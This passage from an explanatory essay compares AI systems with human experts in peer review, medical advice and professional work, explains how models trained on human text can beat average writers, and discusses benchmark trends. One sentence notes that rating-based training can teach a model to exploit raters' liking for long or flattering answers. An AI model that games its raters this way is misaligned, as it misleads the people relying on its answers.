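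A small but consistent advantage is enough to produce a win rate near 100%, so such a rate doesn't mean that the human reviews were bad. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, finds such a one-sided result suspicious and relays several criticisms of the design. A language model produced the criteria for the comparison, and nobody checked them against criteria that people had written independently. If AI judges and AI reviewers both favor covering every possible topic, a shorter review that focuses on one fatal flaw may lose unfairly.

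#### What the editors preferred

As a check that doesn't depend on an AI judge, three former editors of leading journals each compared ten randomly selected pairs of reviews. Together they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%). Turner notes that they didn't know an AI had written one of the reviews in each pair, so they had less reason than most raters to look for signs of AI writing.

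Thirty independent judgements would give a 95% interval from about 70% to 95%. The true interval is wider because just three editors each judged several pairs. The editors clearly preferred the AI reviews, but the sample is too small to show whether they would have agreed with GPT-5.5's almost perfect score.

The editors hadn't read the manuscripts either, and Erz reports signs that they weren't specialists in the manuscripts' subjects. An editor without that background can judge whether a review is clear, specific and constructive, but will easily miss a confident criticism that rests on a misunderstanding of the field.

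King and Worthington therefore also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. Claims were judged wrong in 152 of 956 assessments (15.9%) for the human reviews and 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) for the AI reviews written without tools. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. This check works well when a reviewer has misread a table, but it can't detect a false statement about other research in the field, which the manuscript may not mention.

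The two researchers disclosed a conflict of interest because they helped create and run rapidPeer, but a finding that AI beats the service's reviewers is unlikely to promote the service. A more important limit is that most of the manuscripts were quantitative social science. Erz notes that very few were qualitative, and reviewing work based on interviews or historical sources may require different skills. The study also didn't follow what authors did with the advice, so we don't know whether the AI reviews led to better papers.

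### Judging one criticism at a time

Comparing whole reviews doesn't show which criticisms were good. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 separate criticisms. Seventy-three of the papers came from *Nature Communications*. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating the criticisms of papers in their own subfields.

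The raters first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated how much it mattered. If it mattered at least a little, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The human criticisms came from the journals' official reviews, with up to three reviewers per paper. The AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could also open the papers' supplementary files and code.

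On a combined score for all three criteria, GPT-5.2 got 60.0% and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper got 48.2%. The other two models did about as well as the top-rated human reviewer. This comparison favored the human reviewers, because the researchers used the same ratings to pick the best of up to three for each paper.

Other parts of the design favoured the models. The researchers allowed each AI reviewer at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had written as many as they liked. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and the human reviews 8.8. Suppose a model makes four criticisms, three of them good, and a person makes nine, five of them good. The model has the better rate, 75% against 56%, but the author gets two more good criticisms from the person, along with three more bad ones. Which review is more useful depends on how long it takes to recognise and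 dismiss a bad criticism.

The format probably helped the models too. In the examples Kim and colleagues print, the AI criticism is a claim followed by quotations from the paper, its code and outside documentation, each with a comment. The human criticisms are a few ordinary sentences. The AI's format makes it easier to score well for evidence, and most raters could probably also tell from it which criticisms were the AI's.

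#### Where the human reviewers did better

The top-rated human reviewers made fewer incorrect criticisms than the models. The models' advantage was that their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. Most of the models' mistakes came from not knowing a subfield's usual methods, losing track of material spread over a long paper and its supplements, or treating a minor issue as a major one.

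This seems to contradict the Harvard study, where the human reviewers made about three times as many errors. The Harvard study used a newer model and mostly social science manuscripts, and counted a claim as wrong only when the manuscript contradicted it. The scientists in Kim's study could also reject a criticism that showed ignorance of their subfield. So AI reviewers may be better at reading a manuscript accurately and worse at knowing what specialists take for granted, though the newer model could also explain the different results.

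Human reviewers also differed more from one another, with two reviewers of the same paper sharing 3% of their criticisms, compared with 21% for two AI reviewers. An editor who replaces three people with three models will therefore get less variety than the number of reviews suggests. Adding one model to a human panel looks more promising, since about a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points no human reviewer had mentioned. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers rather than replace them.

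### Better reviews and better decisions

Journals also use reviews to decide what to publish. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) took 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, which had accepted half of them and rejected the other half. They compared the 77 original human reviews with 41 from AI systems (Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini).

The blinding in this study was unusually careful. Two investigators rewrote all 118 reviews in one template, removing bullet points, standard headings and stock openings. Two editors who didn't know the sources then scored each review from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, such as precision, balance and politeness. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human ones 11.4. The investigators knew who had written each review when they rewrote it, so they could have accidentally improved one side, but the shared template made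 it harder for the editors to reward an AI's formatting.

The higher scores weren't accompanied by better predictions of the journal's decisions. The AI recommendation matched the decision for 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5%), and the majority view of the human reviewers matched it for 23 of 32 (71.9%), excluding eight manuscripts on which the reviewers split evenly. Individual reviews matched the decision at almost the same rate, 68.3% for AI and 67.5% for people.

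Zancanaro and colleagues call the AI reviews "non-inferior" on this measure, but they set no limit on how much worse an AI could be and still count as non-inferior. With so few manuscripts, the gap of 4.4 points has a margin of error of roughly 21 points, so the AI could be anywhere from 26 points worse than the human majority to 17 points better.

The journal's decision is also a poor standard for this comparison. The editors made it after reading the human reviews, so those reviews could have influenced it, while the AI reviews couldn't. Such decisions are also partly luck. Kim and colleagues describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Even a reviewer with excellent judgement would often disagree with decisions like these.

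### Recent results that favour people

Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared human reviewers with ChatGPT on 119 *BMJ Open* articles and reached a very different conclusion from the Harvard study. According to King and Worthington, the human reports raised more detailed and more varied points. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context.

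The finding about variety fits the low overlap between human reviewers in Kim's study and is compatible with high ratings for AI reviews. An editor may prefer one clear, well-organised AI review to a human one, but an author who gets reviews from several people learns more from their differences. Researchers could test this by comparing sets of three reviews instead of single reviews.

*Can AI Replace Human Peer Reviewers?* (Pichappan and Pichappan) also found that experts rated human reviews above AI ones. Five experts in the field used 12 criteria to score 141 reviews of 62 manuscripts from a computing book series. The human reviews averaged 3.98 and the AI reviews 3.15. People were particularly strong at criticising methods and placing a manuscript among earlier research.

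That AI average combines four systems of very different quality, including ChatGPT 3.5, the generation that Ayers and colleagues tested in 2022. If three of the systems had averaged 2.9 and the fourth 3.9, the overall average would still be 3.15, but the best system would have nearly matched the human reviewers. The study supports the claim that people wrote better reviews than a typical chatbot in this mixed group. That finding is less useful to someone who can choose which model to use.

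*Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, a study of ophthalmology manuscripts, concludes that AI should not take part in reviewing, but it too is limited by its use of old models, ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Neither would give a firm recommendation to accept or reject, whereas the AI reviewers in the cardiology study recommended rejection in 41% of their reviews.

But the models' age can't be the whole explanation, because some old models have done well. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, reports early results for five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. An experienced editor rated how well the reviews identified a manuscript's strengths and weaknesses, giving the AI reviews 4.12 out of 5 and the human reviews 2.70. These figures come from five submissions and one rater, so they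 are weak evidence of how well the models review, but they show that different raters and criteria can produce opposite results with models of a similar age.

*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro with paid experts who evaluate economics and social science papers. It used the experts' evaluations as the reference, which it describes as high-quality but noisy. This is a sensible way to measure how closely a model follows expert opinion, but it can't show that the model is better than the experts, because a good criticism that every expert missed looks the same as a disagreement. A gap between the model and the experts doesn't prove that the experts are better either.

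### Advice about diabetes

The diabetes study by Guo and colleagues compared how well a chatbot and six specialists explained glucose sensor readings. The chatbot averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the specialists 3.58. The researchers built 12 cases, each combining a real patient's readings with an invented description of the patient, and wrote 12 questions for each. For each case, one of the specialists and the chatbot answered all the questions. The study collected 864 ratings.

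The chatbot scored higher on all six types of question. Its lead was largest for empathy, at 1.06 points, and for how easily a patient could act on the answer, at 0.99. Its answers were longer, but the overall difference remained after adjusting for word count.

The chatbot had been set up specifically for this task. For each question it received a summary of the glucose readings and relevant extracts from medical guidelines, and its instructions covered empathy and safety. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about their glucose readings may therefore get a worse answer.

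The system also avoided recommending any change of treatment, such as a new medicine or a different dose. A specialist's most valuable advice is often such a change, so the study covers only part of a specialist's job. It supports using the chatbot to explain readings before an appointment, which is the use Guo and colleagues suggest.

A single specialist wrote all the human answers to each case, so one who was short of time or tended to write briefly could have lowered the human score on two of the twelve cases.

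### Finished pieces of work

GDPval, the OpenAI study by Patwardhan and colleagues, covers a far wider range of work than the studies of law, peer review and diabetes. In 2025, the best model won or tied 47.6% of comparisons, and the experts preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4%.

So professionals were still ahead of that model, but the size of their lead depends on how many comparisons were ties. If one in ten was a tie, and each tie counted as half a win for each side, the model's win rate would be 42.6%.

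Blinding is harder with finished work than with a 90-word answer. Slides, spreadsheets and reports contain many clues to their origin, such as the layout, the file structure and features typical of a particular program. Experts who recognise an AI's work may mark it down, or may be impressed by how polished it looks. Researchers can't remove all these clues without changing the work the experts are supposed to judge.

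To update the 47.6%, people would have to compare a newer model's work with the professionals' work again, because GDPval-AA only ranks models against each other.

### Measuring results instead of ratings

None of these studies measured what happened after someone used the answers. An answer that a law professor prefers may not teach a student more, and a review that an editor likes may not improve a paper. Salinas and colleagues suggest randomly giving some students access to an AI tutor during a real course, then measuring what they learn.

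Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They gave people who had never tutored mathematics guidance on how to respond to a pupil's mistake. One group got steps that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert teachers. Other groups got steps that GPT-4o had written, in some cases after reading real tutoring conversations that included experts' replies. Each participant then replied to five pupils' mistakes.

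The guidance that GPT-4o wrote after reading the conversations brought the beginners' replies closer to the experts' standard than the teachers' guidance did. This is better evidence of usefulness than a rating of the guidance, because it measures what people did with it. However, the study didn't test whether pupils learned from the replies. GPT-4o scored them, and the researchers compared its scores with those of human tutors. GPT-4o also had an advantage over the teachers, who had to describe their methods from memory, because it could study what the experts had written. The same material would help a person too.

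### The comparisons side by side

The last column gives the claim that each result supports for the questions, people and models in that study.

| Study | Human group | Raters or measure | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas and colleagues | 16 volunteer law professors, about three minutes per answer | The same professors, blind | Models won 75% | The models' short answers beat the average professor's quick ones and roughly matched the best professor's |
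| King and Worthington | Well-paid reviewers chosen by specialists | AI judge; three former editors, blind | AI won 132 of 134 with the AI judge and 26 of 30 with the editors | Editors usually prefer Claude Opus 4.8's feedback on a draft |
| Kim and colleagues | Official reviewers, up to three per paper | 45 scientists from matching subfields | GPT-5.2 60.0%, top-rated person 48.2% | GPT-5.2's few criticisms are better on average, but people's are more varied |
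| Zancanaro and colleagues | A cardiology journal's reviewers | Two editors, blind; match with the journal's decision | Quality 13.2 against 11.4; match 67.5% against 71.9% | AI reviews score higher for quality, with no clear difference in predicting decisions |
| Rajakumar and colleagues | *BMJ Open* reviewers | Detail and variety of the points raised | People ahead | Reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT |
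| Pichappan and Pichappan | Expert reviewers | Five experts in the field | People 3.98, AI 3.15 | People beat the average of four chatbots, one of them very old |
| Guo and colleagues | Six senior diabetes specialists | The same six, blind | Chatbot 4.37, specialists 3.58 | A purpose-built chatbot explained glucose readings better than these specialists, as they rated it |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals from 44 occupations | Experts in those occupations, blind | Best model won or tied 47.6% | Professionals were still ahead of the best model tested in 2025 |

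## Why a model trained on human writing can beat the average writer

The models' wins in blind comparisons seem to conflict with how a language model first learns, which is by predicting the next token in text that people wrote. If it learned this perfectly, it would write exactly as people do, mistakes included, so we might expect its answers to be no better than theirs.

Predicting what writers will say is a different task from being a writer, though the objection treats them as the same. A writer only needs to know what they want to say next, while a predictor has to work out what a stranger will say next, whether the stranger is a chemist or a ten-year-old. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports that 60 people guessing the next token in passages from web pages were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3.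 A model less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size also beat every participant. The gap was much smaller for tokens that were whole words, so some of it may come from people's unfamiliarity with tokens. But even a perfect predictor would continue a bad essay badly, so skill at prediction doesn't guarantee good answers.

### Cunningham's model

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, works out when the objection holds. In the paper's model of learning, a question is a list of yes-or-no features, and each feature raises or lowers the correct answer by a fixed but unknown amount. People see the correct answers to some questions, use them to estimate these amounts, and write down their own answers to various questions. A computer then learns to predict those written answers without observing the world.

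If the computer learns from one person who records everything they have seen, it ends up giving exactly that person's answers, and the objection is correct. If the person records only some of it, the computer does worse than the person on other questions. Cunningham finds five ways in which a computer can do better than the people it imitates:

- **Noise.** People's answers vary at random, and the computer can give the average.
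- **Specialisation.** People mostly write about what they know, so the computer learns each subject from those who know it.
- **Interpolation.** The computer combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.
- **Priors.** The computer starts with better assumptions about the patterns in the world, so it learns more from the same observations.
- **Tacit knowledge.** People can often recognise a good answer without being able to explain or produce one. The computer can learn from their judgements and then search for answers they would like.

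Cunningham argues that reducing noise and drawing on specialists can be enough to beat the average person, the crowd's averaged answer or even the best single person. To beat whoever is best on each question, the computer needs one of the other three.

### Averaging and voting

The noise argument rests on a short piece of algebra. Let $n$ people guess a number whose true value is $t$. Person $i$ guesses $x_i$, and the average guess is $\bar{x}$. Each person's error has two parts:

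$$x_i - t = (x_i - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x} - t)$$

Now square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term disappears because the differences from the average add up to zero, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2 = (\bar{x} - t)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The left side is the average squared error of individuals. The right side is the squared error of their average guess plus the variance of the guesses. Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the average squared error of individuals, and it is smaller whenever people disagree.

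For example, five people guess that a jar of 100 sweets holds 60, 75, 95, 105 and 115. Their average squared error is 500. The average guess is 90, with a squared error of 100, and the variance of the guesses is 400. The people who guessed 95 and 105 are closer than the average guess, so averaging beats the average person but not the best. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between people, so if everyone had guessed 20 lower, the variance would still be 400, but the squared error of the average guess would be 900.

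Nobody can average the names of cities, but people can vote on them. If five people independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that at least three are right is

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.683$$

The majority is therefore right 68% of the time. With 101 people it would be right about 98% of the time. But if each person had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five would be right 32% of the time, and a larger crowd would do even worse.

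### Why copying is not enough

A model doesn't get these gains just by imitating people. If it copied the five guesses about the sweets in their original proportions, it would output 60 one time in five, and its expected squared error would be 500, the same as the mean squared error of the people's guesses.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a general version of this. Suppose $k$ experts contribute equally to the training data, and expert $i$ has an average score of $R_i$. A perfect copy gives each answer with the average of the experts' probabilities, so its score is the average of theirs:

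$$R_{\text{copy}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \le \max_i R_i$$

A model that copies a group of experts gets their average score, so it can't beat the best of them. A low temperature can change this, because the model then nearly always gives its most likely answer, which amounts to a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues show that the model beats the best expert at a low enough temperature if and only if it would also do so by always giving its most likely answer.

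Imagine three chess players who each know a different phase of the game, the opening, the middle or the end. In that phase they always find the best of ten possible moves, and in the other phases they pick one of the ten at random. Each player finds the best move 40% of the time overall. A model that copies all three gives the best move a probability of 40% in every phase and each of the other nine moves about 7%. At temperature 1 it does no better than the players. Near temperature 0 it always finds the best move, even though only one of the three players knew it, because the other two spread their mistakes over many moves.

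Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with small models trained on the written moves of games from Lichess, a free chess site. The models received neither the rules nor the players' ratings. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against a chess program.

At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of about 1500, which put one of them roughly 500 points above the best players it had learned from. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 raised the first model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This suggests that the vote mainly prevented blunders, since weak players often play sensibly for a while and then make different mistakes.

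The third model did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games contained too little variety. They compare a player rated 1000 to one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 isn't just a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. In common positions, the moves did vary less in the games that included stronger players. But three sets of games are too few to confirm this explanation, and models this small may be unable to play much above 1500 however they are trained.

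Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found the same effect with facts. They invented the names in the facts so that the model could not already know them, then simulated experts who each wrote about what they believed. With 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, a model that always gave its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

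### Who writes about what

The proof that a copy can't beat the best expert assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, but real writers choose their subjects. Suppose 1% of people know beetles well and answer questions about them correctly 95% of the time, while everyone else is right 20% of the time. The average person is then right about 21% of the time. But if the beetle experts write half of the text about beetles, a model that copies that text will be right 57.5% of the time.

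The model therefore beats the average person even without a vote. It doesn't beat beetle experts on beetles, but it may beat each of them across all subjects, because a beetle expert probably knows little about contract law. The model also benefits from the effort that went into its training text. The law professors in the contract law study had about three minutes for each answer, while a model can learn from textbooks that took years to write.

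Abreu and colleagues tested specialisation with experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model became nearly perfect, as long as the experts mostly wrote about what they knew. Its accuracy fell as they wrote more about other subjects.

The same mechanism can make a model worse than the average person. Cunningham notes that the people who write most about conspiracy theories or astrology are often the least accurate. In 2023, Cunningham asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of Virgos, and it listed them as if they were facts.

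### When most people share a mistake

A vote also fails when most people make the same mistake. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Asking more people would only have made a wrong majority more likely.

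Expert votes can fail in the same way. The researchers asked art professionals to estimate the prices of modern artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. Most professionals guessed low because they all knew that expensive works are rare, so asking one at random would have been better than holding a vote.

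A low temperature can cause the same problem in a model. If most of the training text contains the same mistake, the model will nearly always repeat it, like the imaginary model that called the Sahara the largest desert.

*Odds Law* (2026) shows that as a crowd grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose people have a 70% chance of being right on four-fifths of the questions, but only a 20% chance on the rest because of a common misconception. Their average is 60%, as in the first example, and a majority of five is still right 68% of the time. But a crowd of a million would be right on only 80% of the questions, whereas a crowd without shared mistakes would approach 100%.

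Votes among models are especially vulnerable to this. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) studied trading signals from language models. The majority of three signals would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent, but the errors were almost identical, and the majority was right 59.9% of the time.

Even when the majority is wrong, some people may know the right answer. Prelec and colleagues asked people both to answer a question and to predict how others would answer, then chose whichever answer got more votes than predicted. When the question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who answered "yes" expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who answered "no" expected to be outvoted. So "no" lost the vote but got more votes than predicted. Across 490 questions, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

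Developers have other ways to correct shared mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains that a model trained only to imitate text can repeat errors from that text, but later training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions.

### Combining knowledge and learning from judgements

Unlike voting and specialisation, interpolation can produce answers that nobody has already given. Suppose one person knows that a café takes £100 on a dry market day and £70 on a rainy one. Another knows that it takes £100 on a dry market day and £60 on a dry day without a market. Neither has seen a rainy day without a market. A model that has learned from both can work out that rain reduces takings by £30 and the lack of a market reduces them by £40, so the café should take £30 on such a day. This works only if the two effects add together, as they do in Cunningham's model.

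Abreu and colleagues tested a similar skill with questions that required facts from two experts. A real-world example is a question about where a film's director was born, when one expert knows who directed the film and the other knows that person's birthplace. The model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. The model could combine experts' knowledge, but this was much harder than voting.

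There is less evidence for better priors. Cunningham suggests that a model trained on old astronomical records might predict the planets' positions by detecting a cycle that no astronomer had noticed, but as of 2023 knew of no clear real example.

Developers already rely heavily on tacit knowledge to train chatbots. Most people find it easier to choose the better of two summaries than to write the better one. A developer can therefore have people rate a model's answers and train the model to write answers that get high ratings. Cunningham cites an experiment in which people preferred summaries by a model trained this way to human ones 70% of the time, but notes that the human writers may not have known what the raters wanted. This training can also teach a model to exploit raters' weaknesses, such as their liking for long or flattering answers.

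### Training on checked results

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a result without human judgment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason why reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks each final answer or runs the code. Training then makes the steps in the successful solutions more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely. The developer repeats this over many problems.

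Unlike a vote, training with a checker can work even when most of a model's solutions contain the same mistake. If 90% contain that mistake and 10% are right, a vote picks the wrong answer, but the checker rewards only the right solutions. After enough training, the model may give the right solution nearly every time.

But the model has to find a right solution before the checker can reward it. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, 16 attempts have only a 1.6% chance of including a right solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as a basic weakness of the standard method, because the problems that most require new ways of reasoning give the model nothing to learn from.

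Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or mainly makes existing ones more reliable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence for the second view. The original model catches up with the trained one when allowed many tries per problem, so it could already find those solutions occasionally. But *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a study in which a model trained for longer solved some problems that the original model had failed even with many tries.

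The two views may differ less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can build complex reasoning by getting better at simple steps. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem 11% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. On a problem with a hundred steps, the same improvement would raise the success rate from practically zero to 13%.

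*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof learned from its own checked attempts and solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest one. Some of its proofs use a different approach from the known human ones.

### A case where most experts were wrong

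In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A carefully spaced grid gives about $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that this is true even for the best arrangements.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that for infinitely many values of $n$, some arrangement has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) checks and simplifies the proof. It says that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture, so a model that only repeated the majority view would have given the wrong answer.

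The proof also looks like large-scale interpolation. It answers a geometry question with tools from algebraic number theory, many of which specialists in that field already knew. Alon and colleagues say one new ingredient is the use of an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems, where the original grid needed only one.

OpenAI calls the model a general-purpose reasoning model but did not explain in the announcement how it trained the model, so the case doesn't show how much of the success came from training on checked results. But it shows that a system that began by learning from human text can solve a problem that specialists had failed to solve for almost 80 years.

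In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, Cunningham (2026) argues that models trained on human judgement rarely go beyond human expertise, while models trained on checkable results can. The distinction is useful but not strict. AI systems have already out-persuaded champion debaters, even though no program can check persuasiveness the way it can check a proof.

A model that learns from human writing can therefore exceed the average quality of that writing, and even the quality of the best human work. But these mechanisms don't guarantee that a model will reach any particular level above the average. With the same method, one chess model was rated about 500 points above the players it imitated, while another was no better than the players it learned from. On a question where most writers share a misconception and no one can check the answer, a model may do no better than they do.

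## Whether a rising trend rules out a stall

AI systems have out-argued champion debaters and disproved a geometry conjecture that had stood for almost 80 years, but these achievements don't show that they will keep getting better. Results collected over several years can show that models have improved. Showing that they are improving now takes recent results, because an average over several years may combine a fast start with a slow finish. For example, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models used to have trouble with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, but six months later won more than nine games in ten at its base difficulty. Even recent results alone can't show that models will go on improving, because that will happen only if whatever has been improving them continues.

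A stall would be a lasting, marked slowdown in how fast the ability itself improves. Scores are an unreliable sign of a stall because they can rise steeply just before one and can flatten while the ability keeps growing.

### Three curves that start alike

Suppose a measure of ability starts at 1. If it doubles every year, it reaches $2^t$ after $t$ years. It could instead follow an S-curve, which grows almost as fast at first and then levels off near a ceiling $K$:

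$$\frac{K}{1 + (K - 1)\,2^{-t}}$$

| Years | Yearly doubling | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three years, the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is only 0.7% below steady doubling, a gap that tests of ability are rarely precise enough to detect. While the level is far below the ceiling, the relative shortfall is roughly the level divided by the ceiling, so it stays too small to notice until the level reaches a sizeable fraction of the ceiling.

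The curve with a ceiling of 100 is 6.5% lower after three years, which a careful researcher might detect if they knew the true growth rate, but they don't. Growth by a factor of 1.956 a year, with no ceiling, would give 1.96, 3.83 and 7.48 in the first three years. These figures are within 2% of the S-curve's 1.98, 3.88 and 7.48. After ten years, growth with no ceiling would reach about 820, while the S-curve would reach 91. A better curve-fitting method can't solve this problem, because the early data contain almost no information about the ceiling.

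A ceiling may also apply to only one method. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) gives the example of computers. Engineers could never have packed a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, but computers kept improving because engineers invented transistors. A series of S-curves, each starting as the last one flattens, can look like steady growth for decades. That growth ends when the next method isn't found in time, and we can't predict from the earlier curves when that will happen.

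If the human average were 50 on the scale in the table, all three curves would pass it in the sixth or seventh year, with no change in their formulas at that point. The average depends on who is in the comparison group, so replacing laypeople with specialists would move it without affecting the model. Models can learn from specialists, people's judgements and checked results as well as from typical human answers, so the average is not a natural stopping point for them.

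### Steady progress that looks like a stall

The opposite mistake is to see a stall where there is none. Suppose a model's lead over a fixed group of people grows by exactly one log-odds unit every year, starting from one unit behind:

| Year | Lead in log-odds | Win rate | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 27% | |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | +23 points |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | +23 |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | +15 |
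| 4 | 3 | 95% | +7 |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | +3 |

Someone who saw only the win rates would probably report that progress had almost stopped by year 5, although the lead grew as much that year as in every other. Because a win rate can't exceed 100%, equal gains in strength raise it less and less, which is called a ceiling effect.

One remedy is to look at losses instead of wins. Over the last three years in the table, the model's losses fell from 12% to 5% to 2%, which doesn't look like a stall. Converting the win rate to log-odds also makes the trend look less like a stall.

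Both remedies stop working close to the ceiling. In 200 comparisons, a win rate of 98% means four losses. Two more losses would lower the estimated lead from 3.9 to 3.5, and two fewer would raise it to 4.6. A few mistakes in the answer key are an even bigger problem, because a perfect model would then score only, say, 97%. At that point researchers can't tell whether a model is still improving or has stalled, and they need a harder test.

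### GDPval and FrontierMath

GDPval, which compares models' work with that of professionals, has produced one of the longest series of results comparing models with people. Patwardhan and colleagues found in 2025 that the scores of OpenAI's leading models had risen roughly in a straight line. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the line had to flatten at some point even if the models kept improving as fast as before.

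The 13.7% for GPT-4o in the table comes from BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, the 74% from an update by Patwardhan and colleagues, and the last two scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | −1.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | −0.10 |
| Best model in the update | about 74% | 1.05 |
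| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 1.59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 1.73 |

The log-odds are only a rough guide, because these scores count every tie in the model's favour. Still, the step after 47.6% was one of the largest, so the models' improvement clearly did not slow down at the professionals' level.

The last step, 1.9 points, is much smaller even in log-odds. With only 220 tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between the same two models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, also varies by test. OpenAI's figures rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, but only from 57.7% to 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs. Someone could therefore have chosen a test to show either that progress was fast or that it had stopped.

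The series then stops, because OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, its next major model, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). A developer may drop a test because it has become too easy or because the new score is disappointing, and outsiders can't tell which.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. GPT-5.5 had scored 35.4% in April 2026. In log-odds, the gain was about 2.3 units in the first nine months and 4.3 in the next five. Epoch revised the problems before the last score, so some of the final jump may come from corrections to the test. Even so, a reader who expected slow,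 steady progress from 35.4% would have been badly wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes Tier 4 as saturated. The next model can gain at most 2.4 points, so a chart of Tier 4 scores will be flat regardless of how models' mathematical ability changes.

### When the test or the comparison changes

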